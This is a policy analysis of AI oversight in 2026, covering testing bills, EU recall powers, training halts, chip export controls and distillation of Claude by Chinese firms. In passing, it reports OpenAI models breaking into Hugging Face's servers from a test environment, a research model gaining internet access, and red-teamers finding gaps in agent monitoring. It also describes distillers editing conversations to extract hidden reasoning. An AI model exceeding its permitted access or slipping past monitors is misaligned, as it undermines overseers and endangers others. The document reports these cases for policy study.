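Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Testers who work inside the company can see what it is training, so the government would rely less on the developer to notify it. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as compute would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because officials can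 measure inputs during a training run. Enforcing a capability limit depends on tests, and a model may gain an ability that nobody thought to test.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes civil penalties for violators. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt models, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Open models nearly caught up with the best closed ones in the 18 months before Kimi K3's release.

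### What the European Union can recall

The European Union's AI Act already grants such powers. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, the threshold above which the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The Commission can demand documents, test the model and, under Article 93, tell the developer to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer who disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

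The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before release, but because of the notification rule, the Commission should often learn of a model while it is still being trained.

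European law treats open models differently from the American framework, exempting them from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass the law's compute threshold for systemic risk after training on about 16 trillion tokens. That is an ordinary amount for a large model, so the systemic-risk rules probably cover K3.

It is much less clear what "recall" could mean for K3. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, but has no separate definition for a model. A carmaker can ask registered owners to bring in their cars, but Moonshot has no register of people who copied K3, and anyone who sent back a copy would still have the original on their disk.

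A recall would probably mean that Moonshot removed its own download page, stopped serving European customers and asked platforms and hosts to do the same. Article 93 applies to the provider, so the Commission would need other legal powers against a company that had already downloaded the file. Restricting an open model before publication would work much better, provided the Commission had the test results in time and the developer cared about the European market.

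### Stopping a run that nobody has released

OpenAI has shown that a developer can pause and resume frontier training. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

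A government-ordered halt would therefore be technically possible. But OpenAI discovered the problem and chose to stop, so the pause gives little evidence about how a company would respond to an outside order it considered mistaken, with a competitor close behind.

A halt order also helps only if somebody notices it is needed. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). Two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, had deep access for three weeks and found gaps in the monitoring. When they began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

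If the regulator had relied on OpenAI's own monitoring in July, it would have missed the same problem. Outsiders with access found the gap in that monitoring, which supports the SAFE AI Act's plan to put evaluators inside companies.

### Models a release review never sees

Some dangerous models may never be released, and a rule based on release doesn't apply when a company uses a model internally for research or programming. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers from a test environment, which shows that a model can do harm before it has any customers. After several failures of this kind, a speaker from LawAI, a legal research organisation, called for mandatory incident reports and "greater visibility into internal deployments". California already requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Of the three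 federal bills, the SAFE AI Act addresses the problem most directly because it also requires tests before internal use.

Theft defeats a review more completely, because a thief can publish a model that officials have forbidden. K3's 1.56-terabyte download would take about three and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second. If the data centre limited outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, copying would take over 14 days, which would give the guards time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025, but they don't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

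In the RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways to steal a developer's weights. They thought that protection against the most capable states would take years to develop and would need help from national-security agencies. A government could make good security a condition of training a frontier model, so that protections are in place before the weights exist. It should also avoid adding to the risk of theft, and officials can do much of their testing on the developer's own servers without giving the government a second copy of the weights. The June order requires protections against cyberattacks and insiders when developers share models for review.

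Government review is hardest to enforce on foreign developers. MacCarthy would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market, for both open and closed models, and use that condition as leverage in safety talks with China. This could persuade developers who earn money in the United States, but it would have less effect on those whose main customers are elsewhere or who publish weights for prestige rather than money. The American government also couldn't test a model being developed secretly in Beijing without Chinese cooperation.

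### Cost, secrecy and large firms

Companies object that review is expensive and, above all, slow. RANE warns that American limits on releases could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. Testing costs little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model. Delay matters more, but GPT-5.6 got its approval after 12 days. That wait is tolerable if it is predictable, but it could grow quickly if several laboratories submitted models at once to an agency with too few testers.

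Secrecy is a stronger objection to the current American system. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules. Conner notes that officials could secretly give one party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other, or favour a company in which the president's family had invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that an administration could demand concessions on what a model may say in return for allowing its release.

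Some secrecy is justified, since developers could train their models to pass published tests. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing the compute or capability level at which review begins. Conner would also require disclosure of any restriction, let courts review it and possibly let Congress override it. None of this would reveal how the government tests for hacking ability, and the administration could publish the deadlines and appeal procedure now without helping an attacker.

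Smaller developers fear that the largest laboratories will welcome rules that only they can afford. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and its support will do little to reassure smaller developers. Obernolte's version of the bill addresses their concern by varying developers' duties according to their size. Its cosponsor Scott Franklin said it focused on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

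Size thresholds protect small developers from the paperwork, but they don't help small customers. When officials choose who gets a new model early, an established bank or software company is more likely to be chosen than a start-up competing with it. The start-up's larger rivals then have the better tool until the public launch, and delaying the launch prolongs their advantage.

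## Computing power: chips, rented data centres and the November 2026 rule

American officials can't inspect a model that Moonshot is still training, but Moonshot depends on chips that American companies design. The US government can use its control over the supply of those chips to influence a developer that ignores its other orders, though only before the developer finishes training.

### The chips behind one training run

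Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the January 2025 framework. Suppose each chip sustains 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, which is roughly what Nvidia's B200 achieves at a little under half its theoretical peak. A single chip would need:

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds, or about 1.16 million days.

A developer who wants the model in 100 days therefore needs about 11,600 chips. Each uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, so the cluster needs about 23 megawatts, as much as 19,000 average American homes. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a November rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300, a slightly newer chip. At that price, the run would cost about $200 million, while the finished model could be copied onto an ordinary disk in one evening.

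Few companies can supply a cluster like this. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. An order for 11,600 chips is large enough for the seller to ask who the customer is. But many ordinary data centres use 23 megawatts, so an inspector who looked only at electricity use could easily miss the run. The biggest clusters are easier to spot. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters of more than 100,000 chips, which would need at least 200 megawatts on the same assumptions.

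The table applies the same arithmetic to three sizes of training run. The smallest is a guess at Kimi K3's run, assuming that Moonshot trained the model's 104 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The last column shows how long each run would take on 330 B200 chips, roughly the number at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply.

| Training run | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Time on 330 chips |
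|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations (K3, assumed) | 217,000 | 2,170 | 1.8 years |
| 10²⁶ operations | 1.16 million | 11,600 | 9.6 years |
| 10²⁷ operations | 11.6 million | 116,000 | 96 years |

These figures cover only the main training run. Developers also use chips to run experiments, generate training data and serve customers, so their total needs are considerably larger.

### Chip rules from 2022 to May 2026

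BIS introduced the first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it was very fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections in China, which were still good for training. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with one based on performance density (a chip's processing power divided by its area), as the legal news service Mondaq explains. Slowing a chip's connections therefore no longer exempted it from the licence requirement.

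Since November 2023, BIS has also required sellers to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going to another country, such as Singapore, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. The same applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in any other country under a US arms embargo.

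In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on direct sales to China, for which it had previously presumed it would refuse licences. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a generation older than the B200. The Federal Register text requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer to screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, including companies whose ultimate parent is in one of them.

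The rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad had become uncertain by accident. The January 2025 framework had moved the rule to a different section of the regulations, so when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, sellers could reasonably wonder whether it had also stopped enforcing the rule. For about a year, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could order advanced chips, and the seller had a plausible argument that the sale needed no licence.

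BIS rejected that argument in its guidance of 31 May 2026. It explained that the licence requirement was older than the framework, so the decision not to enforce the framework had never affected it. This implies that unlicensed sales to such subsidiaries had been illegal all along. However, BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to continue using, storing and servicing the chips until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, points out that the guidance doesn't define a bona fide operator or say how long the permission lasts.

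The guidance therefore did more to stop new purchases than to deal with chips already installed. This resembles the problem with published weights, but chips, unlike files, break down and need spare parts. If BIS had forbidden servicing, the clusters would have gradually shrunk.

### What the November rule requires

Chinese companies could also use American chips abroad without buying them. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. If a Malaysian company bought chips lawfully and rented them to a developer in Beijing, the export rules generally didn't apply to the rental.

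BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this when it took effect on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking. BIS will consider applications case by case.

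A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To find a chip's TPP, multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

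990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = about 758 chips

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives the limit as equivalent to about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. That is low for training. Even the K3-sized run in the table would take nearly two years on 330 B200s, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

The limit is generous for running a finished model. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for K3, so a Chinese company could rent enough chips abroad to offer K3 to customers and stay well below the limit. An Indian or Brazilian company could rent as many chips as it liked, because the limit applies only to companies from embargoed countries. The rule can therefore slow the training of Moonshot's next model, but it has almost no effect on people who want to use K3.

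The count covers each data centre together with any others linked to it. Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two unconnected sites, each below the limit, would apparently be counted separately, and a developer could use them for separate experiments. Training one model across both would connect them, and they would then probably count as one.

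BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products in an online shop or videos in a social media feed, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. Without this exception, large Chinese shopping and video companies might have had to apply for licences to serve their foreign customers. But the exception makes the rule harder to enforce, because the same chips can train a recommender system one week and a language model the next, and usually only the data centre operator can check what a tenant is using them for.

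The rule also makes it harder to move chips around:

- Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that they will end up with someone else. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.
- The rule covers a foreign-made server with controlled American chips inside, however small a share of its value they represent.
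- Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control.
- Factories that make advanced chips for outside designers have fewer ways to show that a chip isn't a restricted AI chip.

BIS also threatens to act against countries that tolerate evasion, with measures that include import restrictions and new licence requirements.

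On the same day, BIS formally rescinded the January 2025 framework. Morrison Foerster notes that this removed entry 4E091, which required a licence for unpublished weights. The US government therefore dropped its only general licensing rule for weights as it extended its control over the chips used to produce them.

According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS will still have to interpret the rule, process applications and investigate breaches. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold and the method of counting linked sites could still change.

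### Data centres that already have Chinese customers

The November rule is legally more cautious than the order that shut down Fable 5. Lutnick treated access to a model as an export, but many lawyers doubt that it is one. The November rule requires a licence for sending a chip, which is clearly an export, and makes that requirement depend on who will use the chip later. It does not treat renting out the chip as an export.

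This works well for chips that haven't shipped yet. Chips already in a data centre are harder to control, because there may be no new shipment to license. For these, BIS relies on another part of the regulations, which treats a change in an item's use or user as a transfer within the foreign country. An operator that bought chips for Malaysian banks and then rents a large number of them to Moonshot therefore needs a licence, even if it wasn't the original importer.

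An operator who was already serving large Chinese customers before 19 November has no change of use to report. BIS has given these operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of these older arrangements contestable.

The threat will work best on companies that plan to grow. A data centre that can't buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will soon lose customers to one that can, so it has a strong reason to give up its Chinese tenants. A company that has all the chips it expects to need has less to lose. If its building and owners are outside the United States, officials may have few other ways to make it comply.

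Early signs suggest that operators are taking the rule seriously. The Business Times ran a headline in late November that data centres in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. By then the rental price of a B300 had fallen 7 percent from $7.72 an hour at the end of October. The departure of Chinese customers would lower prices, but prices might have fallen anyway as more chips became available. The chips those customers give up remain in use, and some will probably go to American developers.

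### The forecasts for Kimi K4

According to KIberblick, The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in K3's development. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, describes the allegation that some of the hardware was export-controlled. In Thailand, Moonshot allegedly used GB300 systems, which combine B300 chips with Nvidia's own processors.

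Using such chips may have been legal. If a Thai company had bought the machines for itself and rented them to Moonshot, BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions would have supported the arrangement. If Moonshot or one of its subsidiaries was the real buyer, the seller needed a licence. Since 19 November, the seller would generally need a licence in either case, because Thailand is one of five countries on the new list and a cluster big enough to train K3 would exceed the limit for Chinese customers.

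Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that in July Moonshot was planning to train Kimi K4, a significantly larger model than K3, and was looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. A Reuters report published in The Business Times on 26 November described how the new rule might affect that plan. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the matter said the company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. K3 appeared in July 2026, so in that case K4 would slip from about January 2027 to mid-2027 at the earliest. Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, is also late, though the chip rule is only part of the reason.

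These are insiders' forecasts, and the rule was a week old when Reuters published them. The 12-month figure also assumes a complete loss of access, while the rule allows modest rentals and lets companies apply for licences. Moonshot could train a smaller K4 and keep to its schedule. The sources may have been trying to prepare investors for a late model, for example, or to persuade officials that the rule is too harsh. Even so, the forecast is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese developers can easily replace American chips, because if they could, losing access to foreign data centres wouldn't double the time between models.

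### Smuggled, rented and Chinese chips

People who doubt that chip controls work often point to smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Most of the best chips available then were of the H100 generation. If each sustained 400 trillion operations per second, a developer could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days with about 29,000 chips, roughly a fifth of the middle estimate.

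Smuggling on this scale is a serious failure of enforcement, but it doesn't mean that any single developer had 29,000 smuggled chips in one place. Smugglers deliver chips in batches to many buyers, who pay extra and can't rely on the manufacturer for repairs. Large training runs need thousands of identical machines that work together without constant failures. Smuggled chips are therefore more useful for research and for running models than for the largest training runs, although a buyer with enough money and patience could still assemble a cluster.

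Rental was the easier route because it was mostly legal. It can also involve several companies, which makes the real customer hard to identify. According to The Business Times, The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. A chip seller would have had to look beyond YTL and Speedmatrix to find that Alibaba was the user. The new duty to investigate ownership is meant for arrangements like this, but Alibaba might not appear in either company's ownership records, so investigators would also have to check the rental contracts.

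A developer who loses access to data centres in Malaysia could try Europe. The limit on Chinese customers applies there too, because it covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, but Europe is not subject to the additional licence requirement that now applies to Malaysia and the other four countries. An official will therefore see most large chip orders for Johor before they ship, while for Frankfurt the government depends mainly on the seller and the operator to notice and report problems. European operators have a lot to lose if they are caught breaking the limit, since they would struggle to stay in business without American chips.

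Chinese chips are the most important long-term alternative. Alibaba's and Huawei's chips can already run K3, but training is more demanding because thousands of chips must continually exchange results. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If each chip sustained 300 trillion useful operations per second, together they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days.

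So American export controls probably can't prevent China from training a model of that size if its government decides to give one developer enough chips. In practice, many companies and agencies compete for chips, which they need to serve customers as well as to train models. The controls make computing power scarcer and more expensive for all, and force each to choose between uses. This slows commercial developers such as Moonshot more than it would slow the kind of secret military project that Amodei fears most, because such a project would have first claim on chips made in China.

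The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips, which helps Huawei pay for better ones. Supporters of selling H200s to China hope to keep these companies dependent on Nvidia, but the H200s would also help the companies train models now. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly Huawei could improve without the extra customers, and nobody can observe that directly.

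### Fewer chips, more buildings

A compute limit becomes less effective when developers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations, and training costs have been falling for years. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times, the company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. Chip shortages encourage this kind of work, but better methods also help developers with plenty of chips build even stronger models. The November rule is therefore more likely to preserve an American lead than to stop developers elsewhere from reaching any particular capability.

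Training across several sites is another difficulty because it makes a run harder to spot. Shilov explains that limits on power and cooling are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites in different regions.

In a common method, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it on different examples. The sites then combine what they have learned by exchanging changes to the weights. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, like K3, and 2 bytes for each change, one full exchange would involve:

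2.8 trillion × 2 = 5.6 trillion bytes, or 5.6 terabytes.

Sending this much data would take 112 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link and more than 12 hours over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. Developers can exchange changes less often or compress them, but this can make training less efficient. Large companies with fast private links can therefore spread a frontier training run over several buildings much more easily than a loose group of volunteers.

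Using separate sites also doesn't reduce the number of chips needed. Someone still has to buy or rent 11,600 of them for the 10²⁶ run, and each purchase leaves a record. Splitting the run does, however, keep any single seller or operator from seeing the whole project. BIS's rule on linked data centres addresses this in law, but an operator who controls only one site may not know about the others. Officials would have to compare the records of several operators, perhaps in several countries, to discover that they all served the same customer.

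### Checking where chips are and who uses them

Location checks could help detect smuggled chips. A trusted server at a known location would send a message to a chip, which would sign it with a secret key that identifies the chip and send it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China.

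A slow response is less informative, because a congested network can make a nearby chip look distant. A disconnected chip gives no response, so officials would need a rule for how long an owner may leave it offline before an inspector visits. The check would be easiest to introduce on new chips. Owners of older chips might have to install software, and owners with something to hide would be the least willing to install it.

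The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory for exported AI chips. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that can report a chip's location. None of the main changes in the November rule requires such checks. If the law required them, BIS would no longer have to rely only on paperwork to find out whether a shipment was still in the country named on the licence.

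But a location check can't identify a remote user. A chip in Johor would pass whether the customer was a Malaysian hospital or a developer in Beijing. To identify remote users, the government needs cloud providers to verify their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who train large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. It did not finish the rule before President Biden left office. The January 2026 licence conditions require customer checks only from buyers who need those licences, while the November rule requires them from a much wider group of companies abroad.

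Even a thorough identity check may not show who is using the computing power, because the customer may resell it or act for someone else. Providers can also monitor how customers use the chips. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and produces heavy traffic between them, while a service that answers users' questions is busier at some hours than at others. A provider can use these patterns to detect that a customer is training a large model without reading the customer's data, but can't tell from them which model it is or what it will be able to do.

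The November rule also has a gap inside the United States. It applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so on its face it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act could help close this gap. It should be easier to close than the ones in Malaysia or Thailand, because American cloud companies are the easiest for the US government to regulate.

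## Training data: copying from other models and removing hazardous material

A developer short of chips can partly make up for the shortage by training on a stronger model's answers, which the company running that model can try to withhold. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data for a model they intend to publish, so that people who download it get a model that never learned that material. Both controls work only while a model is still in training.

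### How one model learns from another

Distillation usually starts with a base model that the developer has already pre-trained. The developer writes many tasks, such as faults to fix in a program, and sends them to a stronger model, known as the teacher. The developer then discards the bad answers and trains the base model, known as the student, to predict the rest token by token. The teacher can also grade the student's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria to produce scores for reinforcement learning.

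Distillers most want the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, because it shows the student model how to reach the answer. Anthropic measured how much this reasoning helps by training students on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, when trained with the full reasoning, and 71.8% when trained with only summaries of it (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*).

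Copying saves compute because the teacher's developer has already paid for the search. A model that learns by trial and error may need many attempts at a hard task before one succeeds, and each attempt uses chips. A distiller collects only the successful answer, and training on it is cheap. Suppose Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on all 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it between May and July 2026, and that each contained 2,000 tokens (fragments of text). That makes 46 billion tokens. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, the training would take:

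6 × 104 billion × 46 billion = 2.9 × 10²² operations.

This is about 0.15 percent of the 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations assumed earlier for K3's main training run. About 330 of Nvidia's B200 chips could do it in a day, and the November chip rule lets a Chinese company rent roughly that many in a foreign data centre.

The main training run is still necessary, because a student model needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn from a teacher model's answers. Anthropic argues that distillation therefore strengthens the case for chip controls. The argument holds for training the base model, but chip controls will hardly slow the copying.

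Amodei wrote in his July statement for Anthropic that distillation could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but could not make them equal. This is plausible for copying alone, since a developer can copy only a model that already exists. But the developer can then continue with its own trial-and-error training, and distillation does not limit how much that training can improve the model.

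### Anthropic's counts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million more between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Figures in Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), add up to about 190 million exchanges.

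| Developer | February count | September count | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None given | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None given | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | None given | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
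| MiniMax | 13 million | None given | | |

The totals cover such different periods that they are a poor measure of who copied most intensively. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's campaign appears from its numbers to have grown quickly during the summer, unless Anthropic later found exchanges it had missed in June.

Not every exchange became training data. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic competes with all of these companies and did the counting itself, but only Anthropic can consult the server logs.

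### What a provider can observe

A single request from a distiller may look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis with complete reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Providers can also see how customers pay, which internet addresses they use and how their traffic changes. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

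Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so distillers go through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Banning such accounts one at a time achieves little. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together.

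According to Anthropic, Moonshot also silently forwarded requests from Kimi users to Claude, showed the users Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. These requests are probably harder to recognise than a distiller's own prompts, because real people wrote them for ordinary reasons.

A provider may be unable to detect some copying. The Chinese company SenseTime, for example, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people may have been legitimate users who didn't know that an intermediary was recording them.

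### Whether Kimi K3 learned from Fable 5

White House adviser Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build K3, which Moonshot denies. He presented no evidence that K3 incorporated Fable 5's outputs, and AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot would have had time to distill the model, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

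Fable 5 was available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had about 18 days to use Fable 5. That is far too short to pre-train a model of K3's size, but it could be long enough to collect Fable 5's answers and fine-tune a nearly finished model on them.

In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) repeated the allegation as fact in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory states that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. The agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish, but the advisory isn't careful about dates. It says DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on a list of American models that includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek first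 released R1 in January 2025, months before either of those came out. Later updates to R1 and V3 might explain part of the list, but the advisory doesn't mention them.

Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot extracting Claude's reasoning, but says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed over a ten-day period went to Opus, an older and less protected line of models. Zhipu is the only developer it describes as targeting Fable 5. There is therefore good evidence that Moonshot copied from Claude, but much less that it copied from Fable 5. If Opus was the main source, better protection for the newest model would not have prevented most of the copying.

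### Stronger safeguards and the delay of GLM-5.5

In October Anthropic announced early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. Distillers could still collect final answers.

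许 describes three layers of protection:

- Anthropic restricts access to the reasoning. On its newest models, API accounts (those that developers use to connect their own software) can't edit earlier parts of a conversation if they were opened after 31 August, because distillers had used such edits to make Claude reveal its reasoning.
- Classifiers look for attempts to extract reasoning and block them. They wrongly flag fewer than one harmless request in a thousand.
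- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits and, since 24 September, pay for blocked requests.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

The reduction is probably large, but Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so a distiller who switched to an undetected method would make the figures look better. Reuters' reporting on Chinese release schedules provides some outside evidence. It found in November that stronger safeguards and the new limits on chips had helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The delay suggests that Z.ai depended on outputs from American models for at least part of its work. But Z.ai released GLM-5.4 the same month, so losing some of those outputs didn't stop its progress.

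The public evidence does not show how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation. The American agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't show how much the companies gained. Anthropic's comparison of reasoning with summaries measures how effective hiding the reasoning is, but not how the student would have scored without any of Claude's output. A good independent estimate would require a developer's training records, or two versions of the same model, one trained without the copied data.

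### Who should stop it

Stout thinks the companies that provide access to models should be responsible for preventing copying. They can see new accounts, payments, proxies and patterns of questions long before a regulator could. This makes them what economists call the least-cost avoiders, the parties able to prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Stout also warns of moral hazard. If the government restricts open models to protect laboratories from copying, the laboratories have less reason to secure their own services, and the public bears the remaining risk.

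The three agencies' advisory also leaves most of the work to providers. It recommends that they detect suspicious use, share information with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. Altering answers is risky because a legitimate customer who is wrongly suspected would get worse results without knowing why.

But providers don't bear all the harm from copying. If a distilled model helps a criminal break into a hospital, the hospital suffers, while the provider has earned money from the distiller's requests. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. It acknowledges that doing nothing would be easier for a provider, since distillers are paying customers.

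If one provider protects its model well, distillers may also switch to another provider's model. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's skill at cyberattacks but gave up because Fable 5's safeguards made its answers less useful. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. Zhipu later published the weights of GLM 5.3.

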